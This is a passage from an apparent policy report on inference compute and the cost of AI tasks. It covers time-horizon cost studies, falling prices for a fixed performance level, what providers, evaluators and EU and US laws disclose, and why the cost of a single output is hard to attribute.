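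Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it is weaker than that sounds. The chart covered only a handful of models, and Ord compared hourly cost with time horizon, not release date, so the rise over time is an inference. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an especially expensive model. OpenAI's reasoning models account for much of the upward trend, but Ord noticed that they looked oddly expensive and warned that their true costs might be several times lower.

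### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to calculate the cost of each run as a share of what a person would have charged for the same task. It included only successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50 percent time horizon. The median ratio was roughly 3 percent for current frontier models, and it showed no upward trend across successive models, even as their time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

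Longer tasks didn't cost more relative to human labour either. Among successful runs they cost slightly less, though the author attributed this to selection, since models complete few very long tasks and those are probably the cheaper ones.

The reply also tested whether progress depends on unlimited budgets. For a task of a given length, its author estimated the chance that a model would both succeed and stay below a cost cap:

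P(succeeds within the cap) = P(succeeds) × P(cost is below the cap, given success)

A model's affordable time horizon is the longest task it has at least a 50 percent chance of completing within the cost cap. The caps ranged from a quarter of human cost down to one thirty-second, which is $3.75 for a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. Tight caps ruled out some models and shortened the horizons of others, but horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with or without a cap. At 80 percent reliability, fewer models qualified, and the doubling times were 2.8 to 3.1 months.

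These numbers have weaknesses. METR's records give only a total token count for most runs, so the author multiplied it by the average of each model's input and output prices. That assumes an even split between input and output tokens, which the author checked against only a few tasks with known costs. METR also used different scaffolds for different models. The 3 percent leaves out failed attempts. At the 50 percent horizon a model fails half the time, so if a failure costs as much as a success, each success costs about 6 percent of the human price, plus the work of finding out which attempts failed. Failed runs were also expensive for some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but including failures did not produce an upward trend.

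### Why the two methods disagree

The methods give very different costs for GPT-5. By Ord's figures, it costs $120 an hour at a two-hour horizon, which implies a budget of $240 per task. In the reply's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29.

Part of the gap comes from the prices, since METR had substituted o1's costs for GPT-5's. Much of the rest comes from how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to a model's success rate across tasks of every length and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent, so successes on long tasks lengthen the horizon. Suppose a $5 cap stops GPT-5 partway through many four-hour tasks. Those runs count as failures, which lowers the curve and shortens the horizon even if the cap never interrupts a one-hour task. To restore the horizon, the cap has to be high enough to pay for the four-hour tasks. For GPT-5, Ord's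 method then in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

The reply applied a simplified version of Ord's method to the newer data and got $5 to $59 an hour, between 9 and 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. An error that varies sevenfold between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

In the discussion below the essay, Greenblatt (*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, 2026) pointed out another defect in METR's curves, and Ord accepted the point. The curves show how an agent performs when somebody stops it early, not the best performance available at each budget. An agent that knew it had only $2 might work quite differently from one that expected $200 and was cut off at $2. GPT-5 often left part of its work until late in the run, so it looks especially bad at low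 budgets.

The reply has better evidence on whether AI labour is getting more expensive relative to human labour, because it covers more models and measures what successful work cost. The successful tasks could still have been unusually cheap for their length, but the trend was also flat at the 80 percent horizon, where models succeed on most tasks and selection matters less. Ord's figures instead show fairly well how large a budget a tester must allow before a model reaches its full time horizon. For GPT-5, this was far more than the cost of a typical successful task would suggest. An evaluator who set the budget at the median cost of a success would underestimate the horizon, as happened with AISI's smaller token budgets.

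### Larger tasks or heavier spending

Greenblatt proposed a distinction that explains most of the disagreement. A model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task, one that would also have taken a person longer. Or it may use more compute on a task of the same size. A simple identity separates the two:

cost per task = human hours × human hourly wage × cost ratio

where the cost ratio is the model's cost as a fraction of the human's. At $120 an hour and a ratio of 3 percent, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an eight-hour task costs $28.80. A one-hour task also costs $28.80 if the ratio is 24 percent. The two bills are identical, but the first model can do a day's work and the second may only be trying very hard at an hour's work.

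Greenblatt used the term "inference scaling" only for a rise in the cost of AI relative to human labor. Gains from raising this ratio run out when AI costs as much as people do, whereas successive models can keep extending the length of tasks they handle at the same ratio. Greenblatt expected each model to have a range of task lengths over which doubling the budget doubles the length of task it can do, with poor returns beyond that range. Those poor returns might still be useful in work that is easy to check, such as formal proofs. There, a task twice as long might take perhaps eight times the compute, which would quadruple the cost per human hour. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models that extended the efficient range, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's charts used invented data, so this was a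 hypothesis about the shape of the curves.

In AISI's budget experiments, McFadyen and colleagues found that the number of tokens a task requires grows in proportion to the time it takes a person, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person eight times as long therefore needs about 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens. Greenblatt assumed that cost grows in proportion to human time, which matches the upper end of this range. At the lower end, longer tasks cost somewhat less per hour of human time. Throughout the range, longer tasks alone can explain a large increase in tokens per task.

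Ord's reading of the METR curves implies that long tasks are much cheaper still. In the discussion with Greenblatt, Ord estimated that some models' time horizons initially grow as the fifth power of spending, so a task eight times as long would need only about 1.5 times the money. That increase seems implausibly small given AISI's figures. Cutting runs short could produce much of the steepness, because an agent that hasn't yet submitted anything fails tasks of every length. Ord's observation that the curves of OpenAI's reasoning models cross is harder to dismiss. At small token budgets, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5, so a newer model isn't always the cheaper way to do a short task.

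If the ratio stays at 3 percent and horizons double every 3.0 to 3.3 months, the cost of a task at the limit of a model's ability would grow by a factor of 12 to 16 each year, while the cost per hour of human work would not change. In real use, cost per task would rise this way only if customers gave models longer tasks as the models became able to do them.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

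Ord's analysis included only models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the same ability soon becomes much cheaper. Developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and serve them more efficiently on better chips. On the FrontierMath benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate.

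The most detailed estimate of this trend also comes from Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8 percent of the original price (0.53^4) remains after a year, which makes the same performance about 13 times cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the method. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the researchers found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at each date and tracked how it fell.

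Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The rate varied even more with the age of the achievement. The price of reaching a given score fell 66 percent a quarter when the score was new, or about 75-fold a year, and 32 percent a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. In their most striking example, from the fast early phase, the price of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question with an o3 model to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in just under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average.

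Other researchers have arrived at very different rates. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) tracked the price per token of models that scored above fixed benchmark levels. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to get the price of running a whole benchmark. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared token prices within cheap, middle and flagship tiers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built the kind of price index that statistical agencies use for computers.

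| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | A token from a model above a set score | From April 2023 | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Roodman and Bye | The cheapest way to reach a set score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Du | A token from a cheap or mid-tier model | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 or 1.6 times cheaper |
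| Zhu | A token, at a given capability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run by the best model of the day | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times more expensive |

The estimates differ partly because some studies measure the price of tokens and others measure the cost of results. Reasoning models used many more tokens per answer than earlier models, so falling token prices overstated the savings. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is so far below Adamczewski's upper figures. Token prices can also understate savings. In the FrontierMath example, a token price index would have shown an increase while the cost of the result fell.

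Zhu's index differs from the Epoch AI estimate in more than its unit. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects, which measure price with capability held constant, fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average price of models on sale didn't fall. The whole decline came from new, more capable models that cost about as much as the ones they replaced. An index that followed each model's own price, the usual official method for software, fell only 7 percent a year.

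Zhu's index covers the whole range of models, including expensive ones that nobody trying to save money would choose, but this explains only a little of the gap. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a capability threshold, its price per token fell 37 percent a year at one threshold and 57 percent at a higher one, far less than 13-fold. The estimates also cover different periods, which probably matters because Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026.

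A better test would be a quality-adjusted price per completed task. Zhu tried to calculate one but couldn't establish that the price had fallen. The data were too limited to contradict Epoch AI, however. The token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and they came from a single round of measurements in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months.

All of these estimates except Du's tier comparison rely on benchmark scores, and models sometimes score well because test questions leaked into their training data. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but the estimated annual decline shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, and from 0.89 to 0.38 when Zhu ignored the uncertainty in each model's capability. Epoch AI itself says that small models trained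 to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle. Thirteenfold is therefore a reasonable figure for how fast benchmark scores get cheaper, and probably too high for dependable work. (These are also prices, which can fall because a provider accepts a smaller profit.)

Du found that prices fell steadily for cheap and mid-tier models but showed almost no trend for flagships. Among flagships, reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models.

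### Half of the progress on GPQA Diamond

Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why the last row of the table seems to contradict the rest. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, setting a new record costs ten times as much as before, even though matching the old one costs a tenth as much.

To find out how much progress accompanied higher spending, they estimated the yearly improvement in GPQA Diamond scores twice, once with a regression on date alone and once with a regression that also included the cost of running the benchmark. They used 53 price points from models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and measured performance as the log odds of a correct answer.

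The log odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year without the cost control and by 0.68 with it. At these rates, models that answer 50 percent of the questions correctly would reach 79 percent a year later, or 66 percent at constant cost. About half of the measured progress is therefore associated with more expensive runs.

GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions whose difficulty doesn't change, so longer tasks can't explain the higher spending. The extra money paid for both longer reasoning and larger models with higher token prices, but the regression doesn't separate the two. This result is compatible with the flat cost ratio in METR's data because the software projects agents take on can get longer, unlike these exam questions.

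The result doesn't generalise well, though. Controlling for cost reduced the yearly improvement from 2.60 to 2.20 on AIME, and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, although the SWE-bench sample had only 13 price points. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. But it can raise that cost indirectly, because longer outputs cost more, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to make good use of them.

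Even for GPQA Diamond, the association disappeared in a sample limited to the best-scoring model at each date. Scores rose by 1.00 a year whether or not the regression controlled for cost. That sample had only seven models, and their costs rose with release date, so a regression could hardly separate the effect of cost from the effect of time. "About half" fairly describes the wider group of cost-efficient models, but it doesn't mean that half of the gain would have been lost if developers had spent less.

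### What a rise in cost per task can show

When cost and success rise together on a fixed task set, the figures alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra spending. Finding out requires running the older model at the new budget.

In real use, we don't know the size of the tasks, but AISI's exponent gives a rough guide. If customers' tasks become eight times as long and tokens per task rise four- to eightfold, larger tasks can explain the increase. If tokens rise thirtyfold, models are probably also using more tokens on tasks of the same length. Greenblatt and Ord care about this difference because heavier spending eventually makes AI uneconomic. A regulator has reason to focus more on the cheaper case, because a model that moves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks at 3 percent of human cost has gained a substantial new ability, and its users can afford to run it often.

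A flat cost per task doesn't rule out a rise in capability either. If the cost of a given level of performance falls to one-thirteenth each year, a user who spends the same amount per task as last year can buy performance that would have cost 13 times as much then.

The signal is also likely to be strongest before an ability spreads. Epoch AI gives the example of the first AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A monitor that looked for expensive tasks might notice the first run, but each use would look cheap by the time thousands of people could afford the ability.

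## What do companies, evaluators and laws disclose today?

Customers who pay by the token can see how many tokens each request used, including hidden reasoning tokens. Evaluators publish what it cost to run a model on their tests. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to keeping a record of a figure for inference compute, but that figure wouldn't change even if every answer took twenty times as many tokens. Nobody publishes regular figures for how much compute a provider's customers use per request or per task in their real work.

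| Disclosure | Who sees it | How often | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | The customer who sent the request | Every request | Tokens of several types |
| Price lists | Everyone | When prices change | Dollars per million tokens |
| Benchmark costs | Everyone | Usually once per model | Dollars per task or per run |
| EU model documentation | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request | FLOP for a task the provider describes |
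| EU data-centre reports | An EU database, with combined figures for the public | Yearly | Energy used by a whole site |

### Usage records

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a usage record with each API response. A sample record in OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The customer would have paid for all 1,186 output tokens but received only about 160 of them as text. OpenAI's models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response.

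Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives a similar example in which 312 of 348 output tokens were reasoning. Customers can see a summary of the reasoning or none of it, and they pay the same either way. Google also charges for the full reasoning while showing only a summary. In these examples, judging a model's effort by the length of its visible answers would miss about nine tenths of its output, but the usage record includes all of it.

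The records cover more than reasoning. The sample in Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, the Spanish-language page of its technical reference, counts text newly stored in the cache separately from text read back from it. It also gives the number of web searches and page fetches and shows whether the request ran in a faster mode. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* lists a separate count for tokens used by tools.

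The three companies organise their records differently, however, so fields with similar names can't be compared directly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Part of the output count | Part of the output count | Separate from the output count |
| Input read from the cache | Part of the input count | Separate from the input count | Part of the input count |

An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, works through a request with 500 new input tokens, 2,000 cached ones, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply. OpenAI would report about 2,500 input tokens and 3,300 output tokens. For the same work, Anthropic's main input count would be 500, and Google's main output count would be 300, with the reasoning tokens reported in a separate field. A regulator who compared only the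 output counts would conclude that OpenAI's model had written eleven times as much as Google's.

The fields also change over time. According to the same forum discussion, OpenAI reports and charges separately for writing text to the cache from GPT-5.6 onwards, at 1.25 times the normal input price, but doesn't do so for older models. Sometimes a count is missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that one Gemini model was reasoning but its records for large batches of requests left out the reasoning count. This is only one complaint, but the customer had no other way to track how much the model reasoned.

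Usage records don't include FLOP, and customers can't calculate it from token counts because the big providers keep their models' sizes secret. A new model that uses twice as many tokens as an old one could therefore be using more compute or less.

These records also describe single requests rather than whole tasks. An agent that makes 200 calls to fix a bug produces 200 records, and the provider may not know that they belong to one job. Anthropic's cap on output tokens also applies to each request, so it doesn't limit how many tokens the agent uses on the whole job. The customer who runs the agent can best add up the records and knows whether the bug got fixed.

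### Prices and account totals

Price lists are public, but they show the price of a token, not how many tokens people use. Anthropic lists five prices per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. New input costs $3 and output costs $15. Storing text in the cache costs $3.75 or $6, depending on how long it stays there, and reading it back costs 30 cents. At these prices, the request in the forum example would cost 5.2 cents, including 4.5 cents for hidden reasoning. If the model used 30,000 reasoning tokens instead of 3,000, the request would cost about 46 cents at the same listed prices.

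OpenAI also lets customers retrieve their own total input tokens, output tokens and requests for each period. Dividing output tokens by requests gives an average that would rise if a customer's staff switched to heavier reasoning. This is very close to the figure a regulator would want, but it covers only one customer.

Records for chat products can be much less informative. Anthropic offers organisations that use its Claude chat product a count of each user's messages and a count of those that used extended thinking. A message adds one to the second count whether it leads to 500 tokens of reasoning or 50,000, so the count would rise if more people turned reasoning on, but not if the model reasoned for a hundred times as long.

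### What evaluators publish

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes costs alongside its test scores. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six effort settings for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

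ARC Prize ran each setting with two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long histories.

| Effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
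| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The highest effort setting was the cheapest with both scaffolds, probably because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer moves and therefore fewer calls. The scaffold mattered even more. At maximum effort, OpenAI's features raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent and cut the cost by a third. Spending fell as performance improved, so a cost figure for this test means little without the score.

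These figures are most useful when they show score and cost for successive systems on the same test. In a December 2025 review of the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC Prize reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task, while the winner of its public competition scored 24 percent at $0.20. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent by November 2026, but the page doesn't list costs.

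The same page shows a clear capability jump on ARC-AGI-3, from 7.78 percent for OpenAI's best GPT-5.6 model in July 2026 to 99.95 percent for its best GPT-6 model in September. Some of the difference may come from the scaffold, but even with the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7 percent, about eight times the July score. A reader would need the July model's cost under the same conditions to tell whether spending also rose.

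ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task but, according to its notes, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that. Applied as written, the rule would exclude some of the runs most relevant to anyone watching for new abilities.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes the cost of running its index of benchmarks on each model. Developers sometimes also release charts of performance against tokens or compute, but they decide what to include.

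Evaluators have the advantage of a fixed task set, but they usually measure a model once, around its release, at settings they choose. ARC Prize's results page has 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, and many cover a model that customers can run at several effort levels. If a provider later raises the default effort, or customers start using the model in long agent loops, the published cost stays the same. The published costs are also what a customer pays, so they include the provider's profit and change when its prices change.

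### The EU's figure for inference compute

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing resources used. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how companies that sign it will do this. Its *Model Documentation Form* has an entry for the "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference". Providers report this amount in FLOP, to at least two significant figures, and describe the task and hardware they used to measure it. The form gives generating 100,000 tokens as an example of a task and 64 Nvidia A100 chips as an example of hardware.

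The provider keeps the figure until the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, requests it. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work. Officials must keep the answer confidential. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the figure. The code only encourages providers to consider making documented information public.

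Some models may not have a completed form. The code's documentation measures don't apply to most free and open-source models unless they have systemic risk. Providers of models launched before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the Green Software Foundation, an industry group that promotes more efficient software.

### Why the figure would miss longer reasoning

If a provider uses the form's own example of a task, the entry is

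reported figure = FLOP per token × 100,000

while the compute behind one answer is

compute per answer = FLOP per token × tokens per answer

The first formula doesn't include the number of tokens per answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and an update makes it reason for much longer before it replies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 10,000 |
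| FLOP per answer | 1 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Answers in 100,000 tokens | 200 | 10 |
| Figure on the EU form | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |

Each answer now takes twenty times as much compute, but the reported figure is unchanged. If the provider also halves the number of active parameters, the figure drops to 1 × 10^16, even though each answer still takes ten times as much compute as before. The entry would also not show a move to agents, because it doesn't include the number of calls per task.

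The figure could also rise when the model hasn't changed. The example doesn't specify whether the 100,000 tokens form one long output or many short ones, and attention makes later tokens in a long output require more compute. The formula from Prucs and colleagues implies that a standard model with internal vectors of width 10,000 would need about 80 percent more compute for one output of 100,000 tokens than for 200 outputs of 500 tokens each. Two providers with identical models could therefore report quite different figures.

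The entry works this way because it is meant to document energy use. According to a footnote in the form, energy use during inference depends on more than the model, so providers need to report only the computing resources that depend on the model alone. That excludes tokens per answer, which depend partly on the user's request, the effort setting and the scaffold. The entry is a reasonable measure of how much compute a model needs per token and could help an official convert token counts into FLOP, but it can't show how many tokens people use.

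The form lets the provider choose the task. A company could report the compute needed to answer 100 mathematics problems, and that figure would rise if the model reasoned for longer. But the company isn't required to choose such a task, and readers couldn't compare a figure based on mathematics problems with another company's figure for 100,000 tokens.

### What else EU officials can ask for

Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission make the measurements comparable by setting calculation methods in a delegated act, a type of secondary law. Euronews (2024) reported that Kilian Gross, a Commission official, expected that once a method existed, the Commission would put it into such an act.

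In 2026, EU officials were still working on a standard way to measure AI's energy use. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stated in May that standards bodies had not delivered the standards the Commission had requested, so detailed documentation requirements were still undefined. The Commission also consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, including during inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results will feed into a measurement framework and possibly an energy label. However, the Commission lacks a legal basis for the label under the AI Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

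A common method would make the figure on the form more reliable, but it would help detect capability jumps only if it specified tasks to complete rather than tokens to generate. All of this work is about energy and emissions, so officials have little reason to specify tasks.

Signatories to the code also agree to provide information beyond the form when the AI Office needs it for its legal tasks. The AI Office could therefore ask a company for average reasoning tokens per request, or for the share of its traffic that comes from agents, if it could show why it needed them. The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since August 10, 2026, on how providers must give the Commission access and how it appoints independent experts. With that access, evaluators could run a set of tasks and count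 the tokens. Both powers could help the Commission investigate a particular model, but it would first need some other reason to suspect that model.

### Regular reports on data centres

The EU already collects one kind of regular report related to inference, but it covers data centres rather than models. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules, which apply to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Each year, operators submit figures including energy and water use to an EU database, and the Commission publishes combined indicators. Germany applies its reporting rules to sites above 300 kilowatts and also requires operators to tell each customer once a year how much energy that customer was responsible for.

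Operators usually measure electricity where it leaves the site's backup power system, before it reaches individual servers, so the total combines training, inference and any other computing at the site. A company could double its compute per task while its user numbers fell by half, and the total might stay about the same. Germany's figures for each customer are more specific, but a customer that rents space for both training and inference would still receive a combined figure.

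Ebert and colleagues argued in 2024 that the AI Act did not address energy use during inference, and proposed an interpretation that would cover it. The later documentation form partly covers it, because a footnote counts inference as part of a model's energy consumption. But compute per task still can't be worked out from the form and the data-centre rules together, because the rules provide only annual totals with no details about models, and the form doesn't include how people use a model.

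### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define the models they cover partly by training compute, and both focus on safety plans and serious incidents. California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months.

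Neither law requires developers to disclose inference compute. They could mention it in any of these documents, and an honest assessment of a model's abilities might have to include it, since results depend so much on the token budget. California's quarterly summaries show that a state can receive regular information about models between releases, including models that the public can't use.

### Figures for real use

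The main gap in disclosure is that providers do not regularly publish how many tokens or how much compute their customers use per request and per task. Providers already have this data, but each customer sees only its own usage. A company that uses a chatbot the same way every month cannot tell whether thousands of others have switched from 500-token answers to agents that run for hours. Some companies have published the energy used by a typical prompt, but only occasionally.

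Even a complete set of customer usage records would leave out developers' use of their own models, because developers don't bill customers for it. A company can run a new model on its own research for months before release, and spend far more on each task than any customer would.

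## Why is the cost of one output hard to measure?

A provider can count the tokens in every output but can't directly measure what one output cost, because servers handle many customers' requests at once and much of the expense comes from shared equipment. The calculated cost depends on how the provider divides the shared expense and which equipment it includes. Reasonable choices can give figures that differ more than tenfold, as much as some of the changes a regulator would want to detect.

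### One request in a data centre

A server processes each prompt it receives, reusing cached results where it can. Suppose a customer asks ten questions about a 10,000-token document. At the prices Anthropic lists for Claude Sonnet 4, storing the document costs 3.75 cents and each later reading costs 0.3 cents. Counting only input, the first question looks about twelve times as expensive as each of the others, though all ten benefit from the stored document. Dividing the total input cost evenly gives about 0.65 cents a question.

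How the cache is treated can change which of two methods looks cheaper. *Think or Remember* (2026) compares agents that keep their earlier reasoning in the history with agents that drop it. Across 103 matched pairs of runs, dropping the reasoning cost more if the server could reuse text the model had already generated, because the server had to rebuild everything after the dropped reasoning. Without reuse, dropping it was cheaper. Both calculations used the same recorded work from the agents.

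The server then generates the answer, one token at a time, in a batch with other people's requests. At each step the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) reports that, on three generations of chips, the energy of a step had a shared part, which stayed the same however many requests were in the batch, and a part that each request added. According to *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026), the longest context in a batch drives the cost of each step. A short request therefore costs more to serve alongside a long one, even though the customer's bill for tokens doesn't change.

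Arithmetic is a less reliable guide to energy use when models activate only some of their parameters. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured several Qwen 3 models on Nvidia's B200 chips. A model with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion used 28 percent as much energy per token as a 32-billion-parameter model that activates all of its parameters. The two-FLOP rule would predict about 9 percent. A model with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model, despite doing less arithmetic, because it needed more chips to hold all its parameters.

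Many providers also use a small draft model to speed up a large one. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Suppose the large model checks four tokens and keeps three. It does the arithmetic for four tokens but reads its parameters from memory once instead of three times. This increases the FLOP count but reduces the time and usually the energy.

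The energy needed to produce an output also depends on the chip. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at matched response speeds. The B200 used less energy in 88 percent of the comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent, but the results ranged from 82 percent less energy to 53 percent more.

Some of the work behind an output happens outside the model. An agent may search the web on another company's servers or run a test program on the customer's own computer. Token counts cover the model's input and output, but not the work these tools do. In a long software build, the tools may use more machine time than the model.

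### One answer with several costs

An example with round numbers shows how far the figures can diverge. Suppose a model with 35 billion active parameters runs on one chip, which rents for $3.60 an hour, or 0.1 cents a second. Each step takes 20 milliseconds to read the parameters, plus 0.2 milliseconds for each request in the batch. If b requests share the chip equally, then

chip time per token = 20/b + 0.2 milliseconds

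The table applies this to a 500-token answer. The last column doubles the cost because the chip is idle half the time, and that time still has to be paid for.

| Requests in batch | Customer waits | Chip-seconds per answer | Cost if the chip is always busy | Cost if it is idle half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 seconds | 10.1 | 1.01 cents | 2.02 cents |
| 10 | 11 seconds | 1.1 | 0.11 cents | 0.22 cents |
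| 100 | 20 seconds | 0.2 | 0.02 cents | 0.04 cents |

The customer gets the same text in every row, and the two-FLOP rule gives the same 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP. But the cost varies a hundredfold, and the cheapest answer takes the longest to arrive.

A provider could defend an even lower figure. Adding one request to a batch of 99 lengthens each step by 0.2 milliseconds, so the extra answer adds only 0.1 chip-seconds and costs 0.01 cents. This marginal cost is the right figure for deciding whether to accept another request. But if the provider reported it for all 100 requests, the total would leave out half of the chip's working time.

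The example is close to published estimates. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) uses one model's design and a chip's memory speed to calculate that the relative cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the number of requests served at once rises from 1 to 70. Across 648 other combinations of settings, the factor ranged from about 10 to 48. Measured energy varies less, partly because a busy chip draws more power. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. For Qwen 3 32B, an average chat answer of 627 tokens took 95 joules in batches of 512, and at their measured rate would take 131 joules in batches of 128.

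### Dividing the shared cost

Providers need a rule for dividing the cost of a batch among its requests. They usually divide it by tokens, which is simple but often assigns cost to the wrong request. Suppose one step uses 30 units of energy, with 20 for reading the parameters, 1 for a short request with a 100-token history, and 9 for a long request with a 900-token history. Dividing by tokens assigns 3 units to the short request and 27 to the long one.

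Economists often divide shared costs using the Shapley value, which charges each participant the average of what it adds to the total across every order in which the participants could have joined. The short request adds 21 units if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is 11. The long request's share is 19. Both requests needed the parameters equally, so they split that cost evenly. Charging by tokens puts 8 of the 30 units, about a quarter, on the wrong request.

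Real batches show errors of about this size. *JouleShare* (2026) measured exact Shapley shares by replaying every subset of small groups of requests, 40,800 runs in all. Splitting each batch's energy by token count assigned roughly a quarter of it to the wrong requests. A small statistical model trained on the measurements cut that error by 60 to 75 percent and took about 0.003 milliseconds per request.

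Each request's exact share of the energy is harder to calculate in a working data centre because requests enter and leave the batch continuously. Removing one request would change when the others ran, so the logs can't directly show how much energy the rest would have used without it. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* proposes replaying the schedule afterwards on an ordinary processor. For groups of 8 to 128 requests, this gave errors of 0.5 to 6.4 percent, while two other methods had errors as high as 72 and 56 percent. It is therefore technically possible to divide the energy fairly, but doing so requires more information than the number of tokens in each request.

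### What each unit misses

Since no unit covers everything, the choice depends on the purpose.

| Unit | What it measures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The length of the work, including hidden reasoning | Model size, work done by tools, differences between tokenisers |
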